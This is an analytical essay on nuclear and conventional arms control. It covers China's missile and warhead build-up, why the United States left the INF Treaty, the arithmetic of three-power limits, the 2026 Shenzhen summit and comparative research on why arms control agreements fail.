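In 1987 China had perhaps a hundred missiles in this range, mostly DF-3s, which were inaccurate and carried nuclear warheads. Chinese leaders had approved the DF-3 in 1965 to reach Soviet cities and American bases in Japan and the Philippines, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026). From the 1990s China added accurate missiles with conventional warheads, mainly for a war over Taiwan in which it might have to strike American bases and ships. The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress document the force's growth.

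| China's ground-launched missiles | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic, 1,000–3,000 km | 150–450 | 1,300 |
| Ballistic, 3,000–5,500 km | 80–160 | 500 |
| Cruise | 270–540 | 400 |
| Total | 500–1,150 | 2,200 |

These totals leave out about 900 shorter-range ballistic missiles (in 2024), many of which can also fly further than 500 kilometres. The totals have clearly grown since 2019, but the estimates for that year vary so widely that the rate of growth is uncertain.

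In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a party. Geography, as well as ambition, explains the high share. Japan, the Philippines and Guam all lie within 5,500 kilometres of China, so a country preparing to fight there would naturally build missiles of that range. The United States has oceans on two sides and friendly neighbours on the others, so it could give up such missiles without losing much, unless it wanted to base them abroad.

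### Russia's missile

The treaty let a party test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained that Russia had exploited this by first flying a cruise missile, the 9M729, well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flying the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could pass as lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a prohibited range. Coats dated the first flight tests to 2008 and the end of the test programme to 2015.

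Russia maintained that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed a launch canister in Moscow, which could not establish the missile's range. Better evidence came in October 2025, when Ukraine said that Russia had been firing the missile at it since August. A Ukrainian military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of violating the treaty but stayed in it. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw. That December the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. It suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August.

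### Why did the United States leave?

The Trump administration's legal ground for withdrawing was the Russian violation. Many analysts thought China mattered more, and others thought some officials simply disliked treaties that constrained the United States.

The timing of the decision to withdraw is hard to explain by a single cause. Washington had known about the Russian missile for years, and China's force had been large for just as long. The violation had become more serious by 2017, when American officials said Russia had moved from testing the missile to deploying it. But the decision came six months after John Bolton became national security adviser. Bolton had called for expanding the treaty's membership or abandoning it in 2011, three years before the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation. He complained that the treaty restricted the United States but not China or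 Iran.

Bolton's record also supports the third explanation, because he had helped take the United States out of the ABM Treaty. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He considers the other side to have been complying when Washington left the ABM Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal. That pattern shows that the United States did not need a violation to withdraw, but the violation in this case may still have mattered.

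American officials named both Russia and China. Trump said the United States would build the missiles unless both countries agreed to stop. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russia for the treaty's end, but he also objected to leaving China with a military advantage. When NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American accusation that Russia had violated the treaty, in December 2018, they discussed only Russia. European allies who feared a new missile race on their own continent were unlikely to back a withdrawal aimed at China, so the administration had a diplomatic reason to emphasise the Russian violation, whatever its private motives.

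Both parties already resented being the only ones bound, and in 2007 they tried to extend the treaty to other countries. That February, President Putin complained that many other countries had the missiles the treaty banned while Russia and the United States could not. In October the two governments issued a joint statement at the United Nations inviting all countries to discuss making the ban global, and Russia later circulated the outline of a new treaty. No country with a substantial force of these missiles took up the idea. China would have had to scrap most of its land-based missiles. The United States and Russia had already destroyed their banned missiles, so they would have given up nothing more, and they would have kept their ICBMs and all their missiles on ships and aircraft.

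According to Coats, Russia began flying the 9M729 the next year. Perkovich suggests that a state may cheat on a treaty when the military balance has shifted against it since signing, and that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. China's missiles, which can reach much of Russia, may therefore have contributed to the violation as well as to the American response. However, the first 9M729 units were reportedly in European Russia and the Urals, not near the Chinese border, which is evidence against giving this explanation much weight.

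American military planners did not present ground-launched missiles as essential against China either. General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking American officer, told the Senate in 2017 that the military could meet all its current requirements while complying with the treaty, since missiles launched from ships and aircraft could reach the same targets. Advocates of withdrawal replied that truck-mounted launchers cost less than destroyers and are harder to find than airfields.

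American actions around the withdrawal from the INF Treaty suggest a focus on Asia. The United States tested a ground-launched Tomahawk cruise missile sixteen days after leaving, and Mark Esper, the new defense secretary, had already said he wanted to put such missiles in Asia, preferably within months. But Australia said within days that it would not host them, and the first launcher did not reach an Asian ally until April 2024, when the US Army took its Typhon system to the northern Philippines for an exercise and left it there. In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced that American missiles would begin rotating through Germany in 2026. Washington would probably have lined up a host country before August 2019 if countering China had been a worked-out plan rather than an aspiration.

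The Russian missile made the withdrawal possible. Without it, the United States would have had no breach to cite and would have had far more trouble with its allies. China's arsenal made the treaty less worth saving, and Bolton's appointment best explains why the withdrawal came when it did. If Russia had destroyed the missiles when Washington demanded it, the administration would have found it hard to leave in 2019, but the treaty's critics could still have made their argument about China.

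Russia's later conduct shows how a third country can undermine restraint between the original two. In 2019 Putin promised not to deploy missiles of this range in any region where the United States had not done so. NATO dismissed the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry declared the moratorium over, citing American missiles in Asia as well as Europe. The United States had sent Typhon missile launchers to the Philippines mainly because of China, but Russia used them as a reason to abandon a promise that mattered most to Europeans.

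### The arithmetic of three

The INF Treaty banned both parties from having any of the missiles it covered. Most treaties on strategic weapons have instead set equal limits above zero, which suits two countries of similar strength but becomes difficult with three.

Let A, R and C be the numbers of warheads that the United States, Russia and China have. Suppose the United States wants to match the other two combined, because it might have to fight both, and Russia wants to match the United States:

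A ≥ R + C

R ≥ A

Putting the second condition into the first gives A ≥ A + C, which is true only if C is zero. As long as China has any warheads, at least one of the other two countries must be dissatisfied. If both insist on their conditions, they can keep building up their arsenals even if China adds nothing. Suppose each begins with 1,550 warheads and China has 600. The United States builds up to 2,150, Russia follows, and the United States now needs 2,750.

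The contradiction is much less severe if the two larger powers will accept somewhat less than they would like. If the United States wants at least a share *a* of the Russian and Chinese total, and Russia wants at least a share *r* of the American number, the most China can have is A(1 − *ar*)/*a*. With 1,550 American warheads, this gives:

| US minimum, as a share of Russia and China combined | Russian minimum, as a share of the US | Most China can have |
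|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 100% | 80% | 310 |
| 80% | 100% | 387 |
| 80% | 80% | 697 |

If both accepted 80 percent, there would be room for a Chinese arsenal slightly larger than today's, though not for one of 1,000.

Russia's demand to include Britain and France would make the problem worse by bringing in about 500 more warheads, according to CISAC. If Russia insisted on matching the three Western arsenals combined while the United States insisted on matching Russia and China combined, both conditions could not be met even if China disarmed completely. If China also demanded equality with the United States, Washington would face two rivals with twice as many warheads combined as its own arsenal.

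### Does the United States need to match both?

The result depends on the first condition, and Americans disagree about it. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States did not need to outnumber its rivals' combined forces to deter them. That October a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that the planned American force would have to grow, change in composition, or both.

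Much of the disagreement is about targets. A country that wants only to be able to destroy its enemies' cities in retaliation needs few extra warheads for a second enemy, but one that wants to destroy its enemies' missiles needs more whenever either enemy builds more. Zhang counts about 320 silos China has built since 2020. Aiming two warheads at each would take 640, more than 40 percent of New START's ceiling. An American president who kept to that ceiling would have to drop other targets, mostly Russian ones, or leave many of the silos untargeted.

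Perkovich writes that the United States believes it needs a larger force than either Russia or China because it must deter both at once, and defeat both if deterrence fails, while each of them has to deter only the United States and its allies. He doubts that Moscow or Beijing would accept this, and notes that supporters of a larger American force have no plausible way to stop both from responding. A defender of the expansion could answer that China was building up its forces even while New START limited American ones.

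The problem extends to India and Pakistan. Perkovich points out that China would attribute its forces to the American threat, India cites China, and Pakistan cites India. A ceiling that China accepted to satisfy Washington and Moscow would affect what it could deploy against India, and India might then be asked to accept limits too.

### How fast is China building?

Zhang estimates China's arsenal at about 290 warheads in 2019 and 620 today. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, a Swedish think tank, also estimates 620 and thinks China may be deploying more of them, according to *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600, with more in production. These estimates are close, given that China does not publish the size of its arsenal.

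From 2019 to 2026 China added an average of about 47 warheads a year. To reach the 1,000 that the Pentagon expects by 2030, it would have to add about 95 a year, about twice that rate. China has many more new silos than it would need for its older missiles, so a faster build-up is plausible but not certain.

Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have about a quarter as many as either the United States or Russia has now. Those two countries hold almost nine in ten of the warheads belonging to the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's growth is more significant when compared only with the deployed forces that New START limited, because many American and Russian warheads are in storage.

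Whether any agreement could cap China's arsenal depends partly on why China is building so quickly. Some American officials and analysts believe it wants parity, or a force that could coerce its neighbours or fight a limited nuclear war. Zhang, drawing on Chinese-language sources, argues that the size of China's force has always depended on which country its leaders saw as the main adversary. By the 1980s China's leaders had a force that could strike back at Soviet cities. They judged it sufficient and stopped building, although it could barely strike the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main adversary. They set the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, mainly because they feared that American weapons and missile defences could leave China unable to retaliate.

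If Zhang is right, China decided on the expansion before the United States left the INF Treaty and long before Golden Dome. Neither can have caused the original decision, though both may affect how far the expansion goes. His history also suggests that China may stop without a treaty once its leaders trust the new force, and that American restraint on missile defence could make this happen sooner. However, official sources have an interest in presenting a build-up as defensive. Silos, mobile missiles and a system for launching on warning would help China survive a first strike, but they would also help it threaten nuclear use in a war over Taiwan, so the weapons themselves do not show whether the build-up is defensive. If the force kept growing well after China could be confident of retaliating, that would count against Zhang's account.

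### Why China refuses to negotiate

China has long argued that its arsenal is too small for it to join disarmament talks, according to the Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026). On 16 October 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's forces were not remotely on the American or Russian scale, the Chinese outlet Phoenix News reported. She said that asking China to join such talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, and that the United States, with its huge arsenal, should disarm first.

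The argument was stronger when China had 290 warheads and most of them could not reach the continental United States. It still has some force because an equal freeze today would hold China at about a sixth of the American stockpile, much as the freeze that Washington proposed in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union behind.

China probably has a second reason, the trade-off between transparency and security. A country with a few hundred warheads relies more on keeping their locations secret than a country with several thousand, which can show inspectors many of them without endangering its ability to retaliate. Detailed declarations about China's mobile missiles or which of its silos are full could help the United States plan a first strike. The build-up that alarms Washington may also make inspection easier for Beijing to accept, as China's force becomes larger and safer.

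American governments have sometimes invited China to arms control talks without hoping that it would come. In June 2020 the American negotiator Marshall Billingslea put Chinese flags on a table beside empty chairs at talks with Russia in Vienna. China called the gesture "unserious, unprofessional, and unappealing", according to CISAC. Perkovich believes that recent administrations have proposed terms they knew China would reject, because the refusal helped them win money for new weapons. Nobody has yet tested how China would respond to an offer to limit something it wants restrained, such as missile defence.

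### Agreements that do not require equality

A treaty could give each country its own ceiling. For example, the United States and Russia could keep 1,550 deployed warheads each while China accepted 700. China would then have 45 percent of the American number, well below the 60 percent in battleships that Japan came to regard as an insult. Washington would also have to give up matching its two rivals combined. China might still accept a lower ceiling than the United States if it exceeded what China already planned to deploy, but the Pentagon would then object that the treaty authorised the build-up it was supposed to stop.

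A freeze avoids the need to negotiate a ratio by keeping the existing one. In the Arms Control Association's December editorial, its director, Daryl Kimball, proposed that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to put more warheads on their existing missiles. The United States and Russia would meanwhile negotiate a successor to New START. Satellites could detect the digging of new silos, but not how many warheads a missile carried or whether a completed silo was empty. A freeze on construction would constrain China least once its current programme is finished.

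Separate limits for each category of weapon could let each country make concessions where it is ahead. China leads in land-based intermediate-range missiles, and the United States leads in nuclear warheads and in interceptors against long-range missiles. Perkovich suggests that Washington test China's willingness by offering talks on trade-offs between interceptors and nuclear and conventional offensive missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres. Such a bargain would not require equality in any single category, but each side would be trading away what it values most. China needs its missiles to keep American forces at a distance in a war over Taiwan, and no American government since 2002 has accepted limits on national missile defence.

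The United States and Russia could also make another agreement without China. CISAC regards this as possible because their arsenals are still larger than China's, and calls a three-way treaty "all-but-unattainable". The main American objection is that a ten-year limit would constrain the United States while China's arsenal grew. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had an "escalator clause" for a similar problem, which let a party exceed its limits if shipbuilding by a country not bound by them endangered its security. The other parties could then increase their fleets in proportion.

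An escalator clause that raised the treaty's limits if China's arsenal passed a set threshold might make the treaty easier to sign. It would not remove the conflict, because any warheads the United States added against China could also hit Russia, and Russia would want the right to add as many. If China passed the threshold, the treaty would allow the same arms race that would have happened without it, but it would at least delay that race and require each side to announce what it was doing.

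On these figures, China's rise has not made a treaty between Washington and Moscow pointless, because limiting the two countries' roughly 8,000 warheads would still cover most of the danger. But China's rise has made such a treaty harder to defend in Washington and shortened how long either country could safely commit to it.

### The Shenzhen summit

Officials from the three countries were already talking before their presidents met in November 2026, but not about numerical limits. *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that representatives of the five recognised nuclear powers met in New York in the week of 5 October to discuss their nuclear doctrines. They have held such meetings since 2010 without producing any limits. In September, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had been quietly discussing with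 Beijing both China's arsenal and their allegation that China carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it.

Trump then surprised many observers by pressing for talks on nuclear reductions at the summit, as *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (Höller, 2026) reported two days beforehand. On the morning of the meeting, 19 November, Trump told Fox News that China was building "hot and heavy". He said the Chinese would ask in return whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons, and that this was hard for him to do. Such a cut would leave about 1,700 American warheads, still nearly three times China's total. If his account was accurate, Beijing had moved from refusing talks to stating a condition, but he may have been paraphrasing China's old demand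 that the United States make cuts first.

The meeting in Shenzhen lasted 80 minutes. In a joint declaration, Xi, Putin and Trump repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement that Reagan and Gorbachev had endorsed in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but announced no ceilings, freeze or schedule of talks. The five nuclear powers had gone slightly further in January 2022, when they made the same statement and said they wanted to work towards disarmament.

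Xi's own remarks may reflect a change in China's position. He called for ways to communicate in a crisis and said that the world should eventually prohibit and destroy all nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). But the Arms Control Association noticed that he did not repeat China's usual condition for negotiating, that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. As host, Xi may have left it out only to keep the summit pleasant, and Mao had restated China's position just a month earlier. The omission will mean more if Chinese officials also drop the condition in the promised dialogue.

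Russia showed no sign of changing its position. Ryabkov said the next day that there were no grounds to speak of renewed arms control talks, meaning talks among the three countries as well as with the United States alone. He said the summit could become a starting point, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but saw no reason to expect negotiations soon. He also said it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapon were appearing, the newspaper Kommersant reported. On 20 October, a month before the summit, he had told reporters that Russia saw no basis for resuming arms control talks with Washington, according to RIA Novosti.

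## What do comparisons of many agreements show about why they fail?

Russian cheating, China's missiles and American politics all played a part in ending the INF Treaty, but one treaty's history can't show how much each mattered. Comparing many agreements might, because agreements that share a real cause of failure should fail more often than those that lack it. But only a few dozen agreements are suitable for comparison, and they differ in many ways.

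### Combinations of conditions

Qualitative comparative analysis is a method designed for small collections of cases like this one. The researcher chooses an outcome, such as success, and a few conditions that might produce it, then scores each case from 0 to 1 on each of them. Software groups the cases that share a combination of conditions and identifies combinations that regularly occur with the outcome. The method can show that a condition matters only alongside another, or that very different combinations lead to the same outcome.

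In a 2024 article, Lippert applied this method to 22 agreements on conventional forces in Europe, from the peace treaties after the First World War to the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. These include ceasefires and agreements to demilitarise islands, as well as the naval treaties, the CFE Treaty and the INF Treaty. He scored each agreement's success by how long it lasted, whether the parties still observed it, and whether they went to war and why. Thirteen agreements scored 1, four scored 0, and five fell in between.

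Lippert tested four conditions: a rivalry between great powers, numerical limits on a country's forces as a whole, a demilitarised area, and delegation, which means giving an outside body a substantial part in carrying out the agreement. His scores give these counts of full success:

| Condition | Full successes where present | Full successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power rivalry | 8 of 15 | 5 of 7 |
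| National limits | 3 of 9 | 10 of 13 |
| Demilitarised area | 11 of 16 | 2 of 6 |
| Delegation | 8 of 10 | 5 of 12 |

The main path to failure combines great-power rivalry with national limits, no delegation and no demilitarised area. Four agreements fit this pattern: the London naval treaties, the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty. Great-power rivalry alone does not distinguish agreements that failed from those that succeeded.

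Consistency measures how fully the agreements on a path failed. The four agreements on this path have failure scores of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 3 out of a possible 4, so its consistency is 0.75. Coverage measures how much of the total failure score the path accounts for. The scores for all 22 agreements add up to 6.8, so this path covers 3/6.8, or 44 percent. A second path, without great-power rivalry, consists of two agreements between Finland and Soviet Russia.

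Agreements that followed the paths to success always succeeded (a consistency of 1), but these paths account for only 53 percent of success. One path consists of interwar agreements to demilitarise Spitsbergen, the Åland Islands and the Turkish Straits. Great-power rivals observed these agreements without an outside body, and most are still in force. Lippert doubts that great powers could settle a broad rivalry this way, because they compete in too many places.

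The result for national limits is plausible. Lippert expected such limits to fail because states can shift resources to forces the treaty does not limit, and because fixed numbers are hard to adapt when alliances change. But none of his four conditions measures new weapons or changes in power, so the study supports his prediction but does not test his reasons for it.

The main path to failure is also fragile. It only just reaches the consistency of about 0.75 that researchers commonly require. The INF Treaty lies on this path even though its score of 0.6 for success makes it more of a success than a failure. If Lippert had scored it 0.7, the path would have fallen below that threshold.

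The study also cannot show that delegation would have saved these treaties. The only agreements that combined great-power rivalry, national limits and delegation were the settlements that victors imposed on defeated states after the two world wars. Rivals who distrust each other may refuse to give an outside body much power, in which case the same distrust would explain both the lack of delegation and the treaty's later collapse.

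The four conditions do not explain why three ceasefire agreements had different outcomes. Kosovo (1999), Georgia (2008) and Minsk (2015) have identical scores, with full delegation, a demilitarised area, great-power rivalry and no national limits, but Lippert counts the first two as successes and Minsk as a complete failure. He suggests that Russia did not see the Kosovo agreement as giving the United States a decisive advantage and already held the territory it wanted in Georgia. In his view, Russia regarded influence over Ukraine as vital. An international monitoring mission with unusually wide powers did not prevent the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

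### When the stronger side gives ground

In a chapter of Lippert's dissertation, which a journal published in revised form in 2025, he and Jordan Becker compared 29 European agreements to learn when the stronger party accepts a loss of relative power. Twenty-two of the agreements kept the existing military balance. The other seven changed it, but none made the weaker side the stronger one.

One hypothesis is that the stronger side gives ground when it is short of money and either feels secure about the wider world or thinks the existing balance is dangerous. All three conditions were present in four cases, and the balance changed in every one. In three of them the stronger side accepted parity: Britain in the Washington Naval Treaty, the Soviet Union in the INF Treaty, and the Warsaw Pact in the CFE Treaty.

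Money seems to matter. The balance changed in five of the nine cases where the stronger side was short of money, and in only two of the other twenty. But the full model is only slightly more accurate than guessing "no change" every time. It predicts 23 of the 29 outcomes correctly, compared with 22 for guessing.

The three treaties that brought parity all later broke down. That fits the commitment problem, since a state that gives up its lead because it is short of money may want it back once its finances recover. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty after its economy had revived. But the pattern is at best partial, because Japan rather than Britain ended the Washington treaty, and the United States rather than Russia formally ended the INF Treaty.

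### Presidents and senators

Comparisons of U.S. decisions point to party politics as a reason arms control agreements fail. Between 1963 and 2021, the United States made 24 decisions about joining, extending, rejecting or leaving arms control treaties, supporting the treaty in 15 cases and refusing or leaving it in nine. Qualitative comparative analysis of these decisions uses four conditions: the president's party, the strength of conservative Republicans in the Senate, whether Washington saw the treaty as reciprocal, and whether the Cold War was over.

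Two combinations account for eight of the nine refusals. Democratic presidents failed to join treaties that Washington saw as one-sided: SALT II, the 1997 landmine ban, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999. Republican presidents refused or left treaties when conservatives were strong in the Senate. George W. Bush stayed out of the cluster munitions ban. Donald Trump rejected the treaty banning nuclear weapons, withdrew the American signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, and left the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory.

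Partisanship explains the ninth case, the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, less well. The case matches the 2002 Moscow Treaty on all four conditions, yet the same president signed that treaty and the Senate approved it. Russian weakness may help explain the difference. Conservatives had wanted to end the ABM Treaty since the 1980s, and by 2001 the balance of power made withdrawal low-risk because Russia could do little in response.

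In this period only Republican presidents withdrew from treaties in force, but Democratic presidents found it harder to get new ones approved. New START passed the Senate by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, after President Obama agreed to spend more on modernising American nuclear weapons.

The best evidence for the effect of party is that Obama stayed in the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it, while Trump left over the same Russian missile. But Obama's choice is not one of the 24 decisions, because the list includes only treaties that presidents joined, rejected or abandoned, not the years in which they stayed in one. It therefore can't show how often a Republican president with a conservative Senate kept a treaty in place.

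The conditions also overlap. The analysis counts Senate conservatives as strong only when they exceed their 1995 level, so every such case comes after the Cold War, when Russia was weaker and, later, China was rising. A treaty counts as one-sided if a major power stays outside it or if a party cheats, so this condition, which is meant to describe American perceptions, also partly reflects shifting power and cheating.

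### Cheating and bad relations

Nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, can be compared more closely because the two main participants stayed much the same from 1972 to 2021. Three factors stand out in their success or failure: whether both governments kept the talks separate from other disputes, whether both American political parties supported the talks, and how new missiles and defences spread. No single factor explains the outcomes, and the successful agreements generally had all three in their favour.

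Bad relations did not always stop progress. The two sides concluded SALT I while the United States was bombing North Vietnam, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped SALT II. After 2001 the governments preserved only their limits on strategic offensive weapons and abandoned those on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles.

"Willingness to shield" may describe these events more than it explains them, because governments' willingness to protect talks is inferred from whether the talks survived the crisis. It would be a stronger explanation if records from before each crisis showed how much disruption the governments meant to tolerate.

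Weisiger considers what might make today's governments want to negotiate again. A nuclear crisis is the obvious candidate, but one over Ukraine might teach Russian leaders that nuclear threats work. He also doubts that earlier false alarms did much to change governments' minds, citing Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that raised Soviet fears of an attack.

Cheating similarly gives the other side a reason to leave a treaty, but whether that side leaves depends on how much it still values the treaty. The prohibited Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk did not prevent the INF Treaty or START I, and Washington eventually resolved that dispute with Moscow. The Biological Weapons Convention survived a huge secret Soviet weapons programme. Russia's violation of the INF Treaty contributed to the treaty's end, but the United States had known about the violation for years before it withdrew.

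### How agreements begin and last

In Vaynman's account of how domestic upheaval makes rivals readier to negotiate, uncertainty means that a state that was nearly sure its rival would cheat, say 90 percent, now puts the chance closer to 50 percent. The state doesn't have to believe that its enemy has become friendly.

Suppose a deal that both sides honour is worth 10 to a state, and one that its rival secretly breaks leaves it 20 worse off. If the chance of cheating is 90 percent, the state loses 17 on average. At 50 percent it still loses 5. If inspections catch cheating early enough to reduce the loss from a broken deal to 5, the state loses 3.5 on average at 90 percent but gains 2.5 at 50 percent. Of these four cases, the state has reason to sign only in the one where it is unsure whether its rival will cheat and can also inspect.

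Vaynman (2026) tests the argument with a statistical analysis of agreements and with case studies, including one of the INF Treaty. Her theory concerns how agreements begin and how much monitoring they contain, not why they end, but it may still bear on breakdown. If doubt about a rival makes a deal worth trying, the deal may lose support once the rival again looks sure to cheat. Changes of government can also bring in leaders who dislike existing treaties, as in Washington in 2001 and 2017.

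*The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) examines what makes agreements last. Governments want a rival's concessions to be permanent but want to remain free to change course themselves. The article compares six arrangements: the Biological Weapons Convention, the INF Treaty, New START, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the American and Soviet pledges of 1991 to withdraw many short-range nuclear weapons, and an agreement to dispose of surplus plutonium. It concludes that flexible agreements, with withdrawal clauses or end dates, last longer, and that politics affects how long agreements last more than technical design does.

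The article's cases support the second conclusion better than the first. Nearly all arms control treaties have a withdrawal clause, so the clause can't explain why some outlast others. The INF Treaty had no end date and lasted 31 years, while New START had one and lasted 15. The article calls its choice of cases a "first cut".

The plutonium agreement failed for a reason that none of the main theories covers. The United States was supposed to turn its surplus plutonium into reactor fuel, but the cost of the factory for doing so rose so much that Obama cancelled the factory in 2016. Washington proposed diluting and burying the plutonium instead. Russia objected that someone could recover it, and suspended the agreement. Relations were already poor, but American mismanagement gave Russia a real grievance.

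*The Irreversibility Paradox* counts only one of the six agreements, the Biological Weapons Convention, as still working relatively well. Its parties do little to reassure one another. They are supposed to report on their defensive research every year, but only 98 of 185 did so in 2022, and that was a record high. The convention has lasted partly because the United States had little interest in building a large biological arsenal. Agreements may last longest when they forbid something their members do not much want.

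### Are rivals' aims too far apart?

That possibility is close to the view of Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best "when needed least". He reasoned that enemies who need limits on their weapons want incompatible things, so agreement comes easily only to friends, who have no need for it. Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, applies the argument to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He holds that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while Russia and China want to replace it and are building up their forces to do so. He concludes that they will not accept limits that get in the way, and he supports talking to both countries but not negotiating treaties with them.

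As evidence, he says that the Soviet Union built its most threatening missiles after signing the ABM Treaty, which many Americans had hoped would make such a build-up unnecessary. He also says that it violated one agreement after another.

The usual reply, from Schelling and Halperin, is that enemies can share an interest in avoiding war and an expensive arms race even if their other aims conflict. Vaynman assumes this but does not try to prove it. The Soviet build-up is also weak evidence of bad faith, because the 1972 agreements deliberately allowed both sides to put more warheads on their missiles, and the United States did so first.

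Recent events count partly against Trachtenberg. He wrote in June 2025 that Moscow had no interest in mutual restraint, and three months later Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year. Trachtenberg could answer that the offer included no inspections and did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. But even if a government accepts a limit because it expects to benefit more than its rival, the limit can still be useful to the rival.

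Lippert's scores support the sceptics more than their critics usually acknowledge. He scored eight agreements between great-power rivals as full successes, but these demilitarised particular places, ended wars or settled the status of Germany. None of the five agreements he scored that limited the national forces of great-power rivals in peacetime got above 0.6. These were the Washington, London and Anglo-German naval agreements, the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty. Such treaties tend to end badly, though some were useful for decades first.

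Gray's saying is hard to test as a general law because, whenever rivals reach an agreement, a sceptic can say that relations must have improved enough to make it unnecessary. A fair test would measure hostility before the talks began. By that standard, the INF Treaty counts against the sceptics, because its negotiations opened during one of the most hostile periods of the Cold War. But relations had improved a great deal by the time the leaders signed, which fits the sceptics' view.

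### Can comparison separate technology from power?

How often arms control fails depends on what counts as success. Lippert's 2024 article rates 18 of 22 European agreements as at least partly successful. The Global Governance Institute's *Stabilizing Europe's Security Architecture After the Russo-Ukraine War* puts the figure at about half of roughly 30. Trachtenberg treats the INF Treaty as a failure because Russia cheated, but *The Irreversibility Paradox* defends it as "a product of its time". Lippert gives the top score to the settlements after the Second World War, but acknowledges that they succeeded mostly for reasons unrelated to arms control.

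His measure is also poor at detecting damage from new technology. An agreement can score well if it stays in force and its parties remain at peace, even if new weapons have made its limits almost meaningless.

The comparisons do not measure technology and power separately:

| Agreements or decisions | Cases | New technology | Shifts in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| European conventional agreements, by success | 22 | Not measured | Not measured; only whether great-power rivals took part |
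| European conventional agreements, by military balance | 29 | Not measured | Only the change made by the agreement itself |
| American treaty decisions | 24 | Not measured | Only whether the Cold War was over |
| US–Russian nuclear agreements | One pair of countries | The spread of missiles and defences | Partly mixed with technology |

The last row comes closest, but a North Korean long-range missile is both a new technology in a new place and a gain in North Korean power. After 2001, missile technology spread, China rose, American politics became more polarised and relations with Russia worsened. Comparing the years before and after 2001 can't show which of these changes caused the breakdown.

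The cases are also not independent. The London treaties built on the Washington treaty, and Japan's decisions undermined all of them. Russia was a party to the INF Treaty, the CFE Treaty and New START, so a change in its policy could affect all three. The four agreements on Lippert's main path to failure come from only two periods, the 1930s and the end of the Cold War.

Lippert also scores each condition only once, mostly as it stood when the parties signed, so the INF Treaty has the same scores for the decades when it worked as for the year it ended. A feature that never changed may have made the treaty vulnerable, but it can't explain why the treaty ended in 2019 rather than 1999.

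A better study would follow each agreement year by year, recording when a party tested a weapon outside the limits, how relative military spending changed, who governed, how bad relations were and whether anyone cheated. It would also include failed negotiations, since a list of signed treaties leaves out the rivalries in which the obstacles were greatest. But it would still cover only about thirty European agreements and a handful of nuclear ones, and governments often develop new weapons because they fear a shift in power. Researchers would therefore still need internal records to show whether new weapons or shifting power worried governments more when they decided to leave.

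## Should limits name technologies or describe purposes and effects?

Treaty drafters can't stop a rival from growing stronger, but their wording can determine how an agreement treats weapons that don't exist yet. A technology-specific rule applies to particular weapons or components, identified by name or measurement, such as missiles above a certain length. A technology-neutral rule covers any means that serves a stated purpose or has a stated effect, such as anything built to shoot down missiles. Most clauses fall between these extremes, and a single treaty often contains both kinds.

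| Clause | What brings a weapon under it | How a new weapon could stay outside it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979), new types of missile | A measured change of more than 5 percent | Improve in ways the clause does not measure |
| ABM Treaty (1972), large radars | Power in watts times antenna area in square metres above three million | Stay below the figure, or do without radar |
| SALT II, future heavy bombers | Ability to do the job of a listed bomber | Do the job without being an aeroplane |
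| Blinding-laser protocol (1995) | Being a laser designed to blind | Blind by some other means, or only incidentally |
| ABM Treaty, definition of a missile defence | The purpose of countering strategic missiles | Have another purpose, or appear to |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Toxicity without a permitted purpose | Have a permitted purpose, or appear to |

### Measuring a missile

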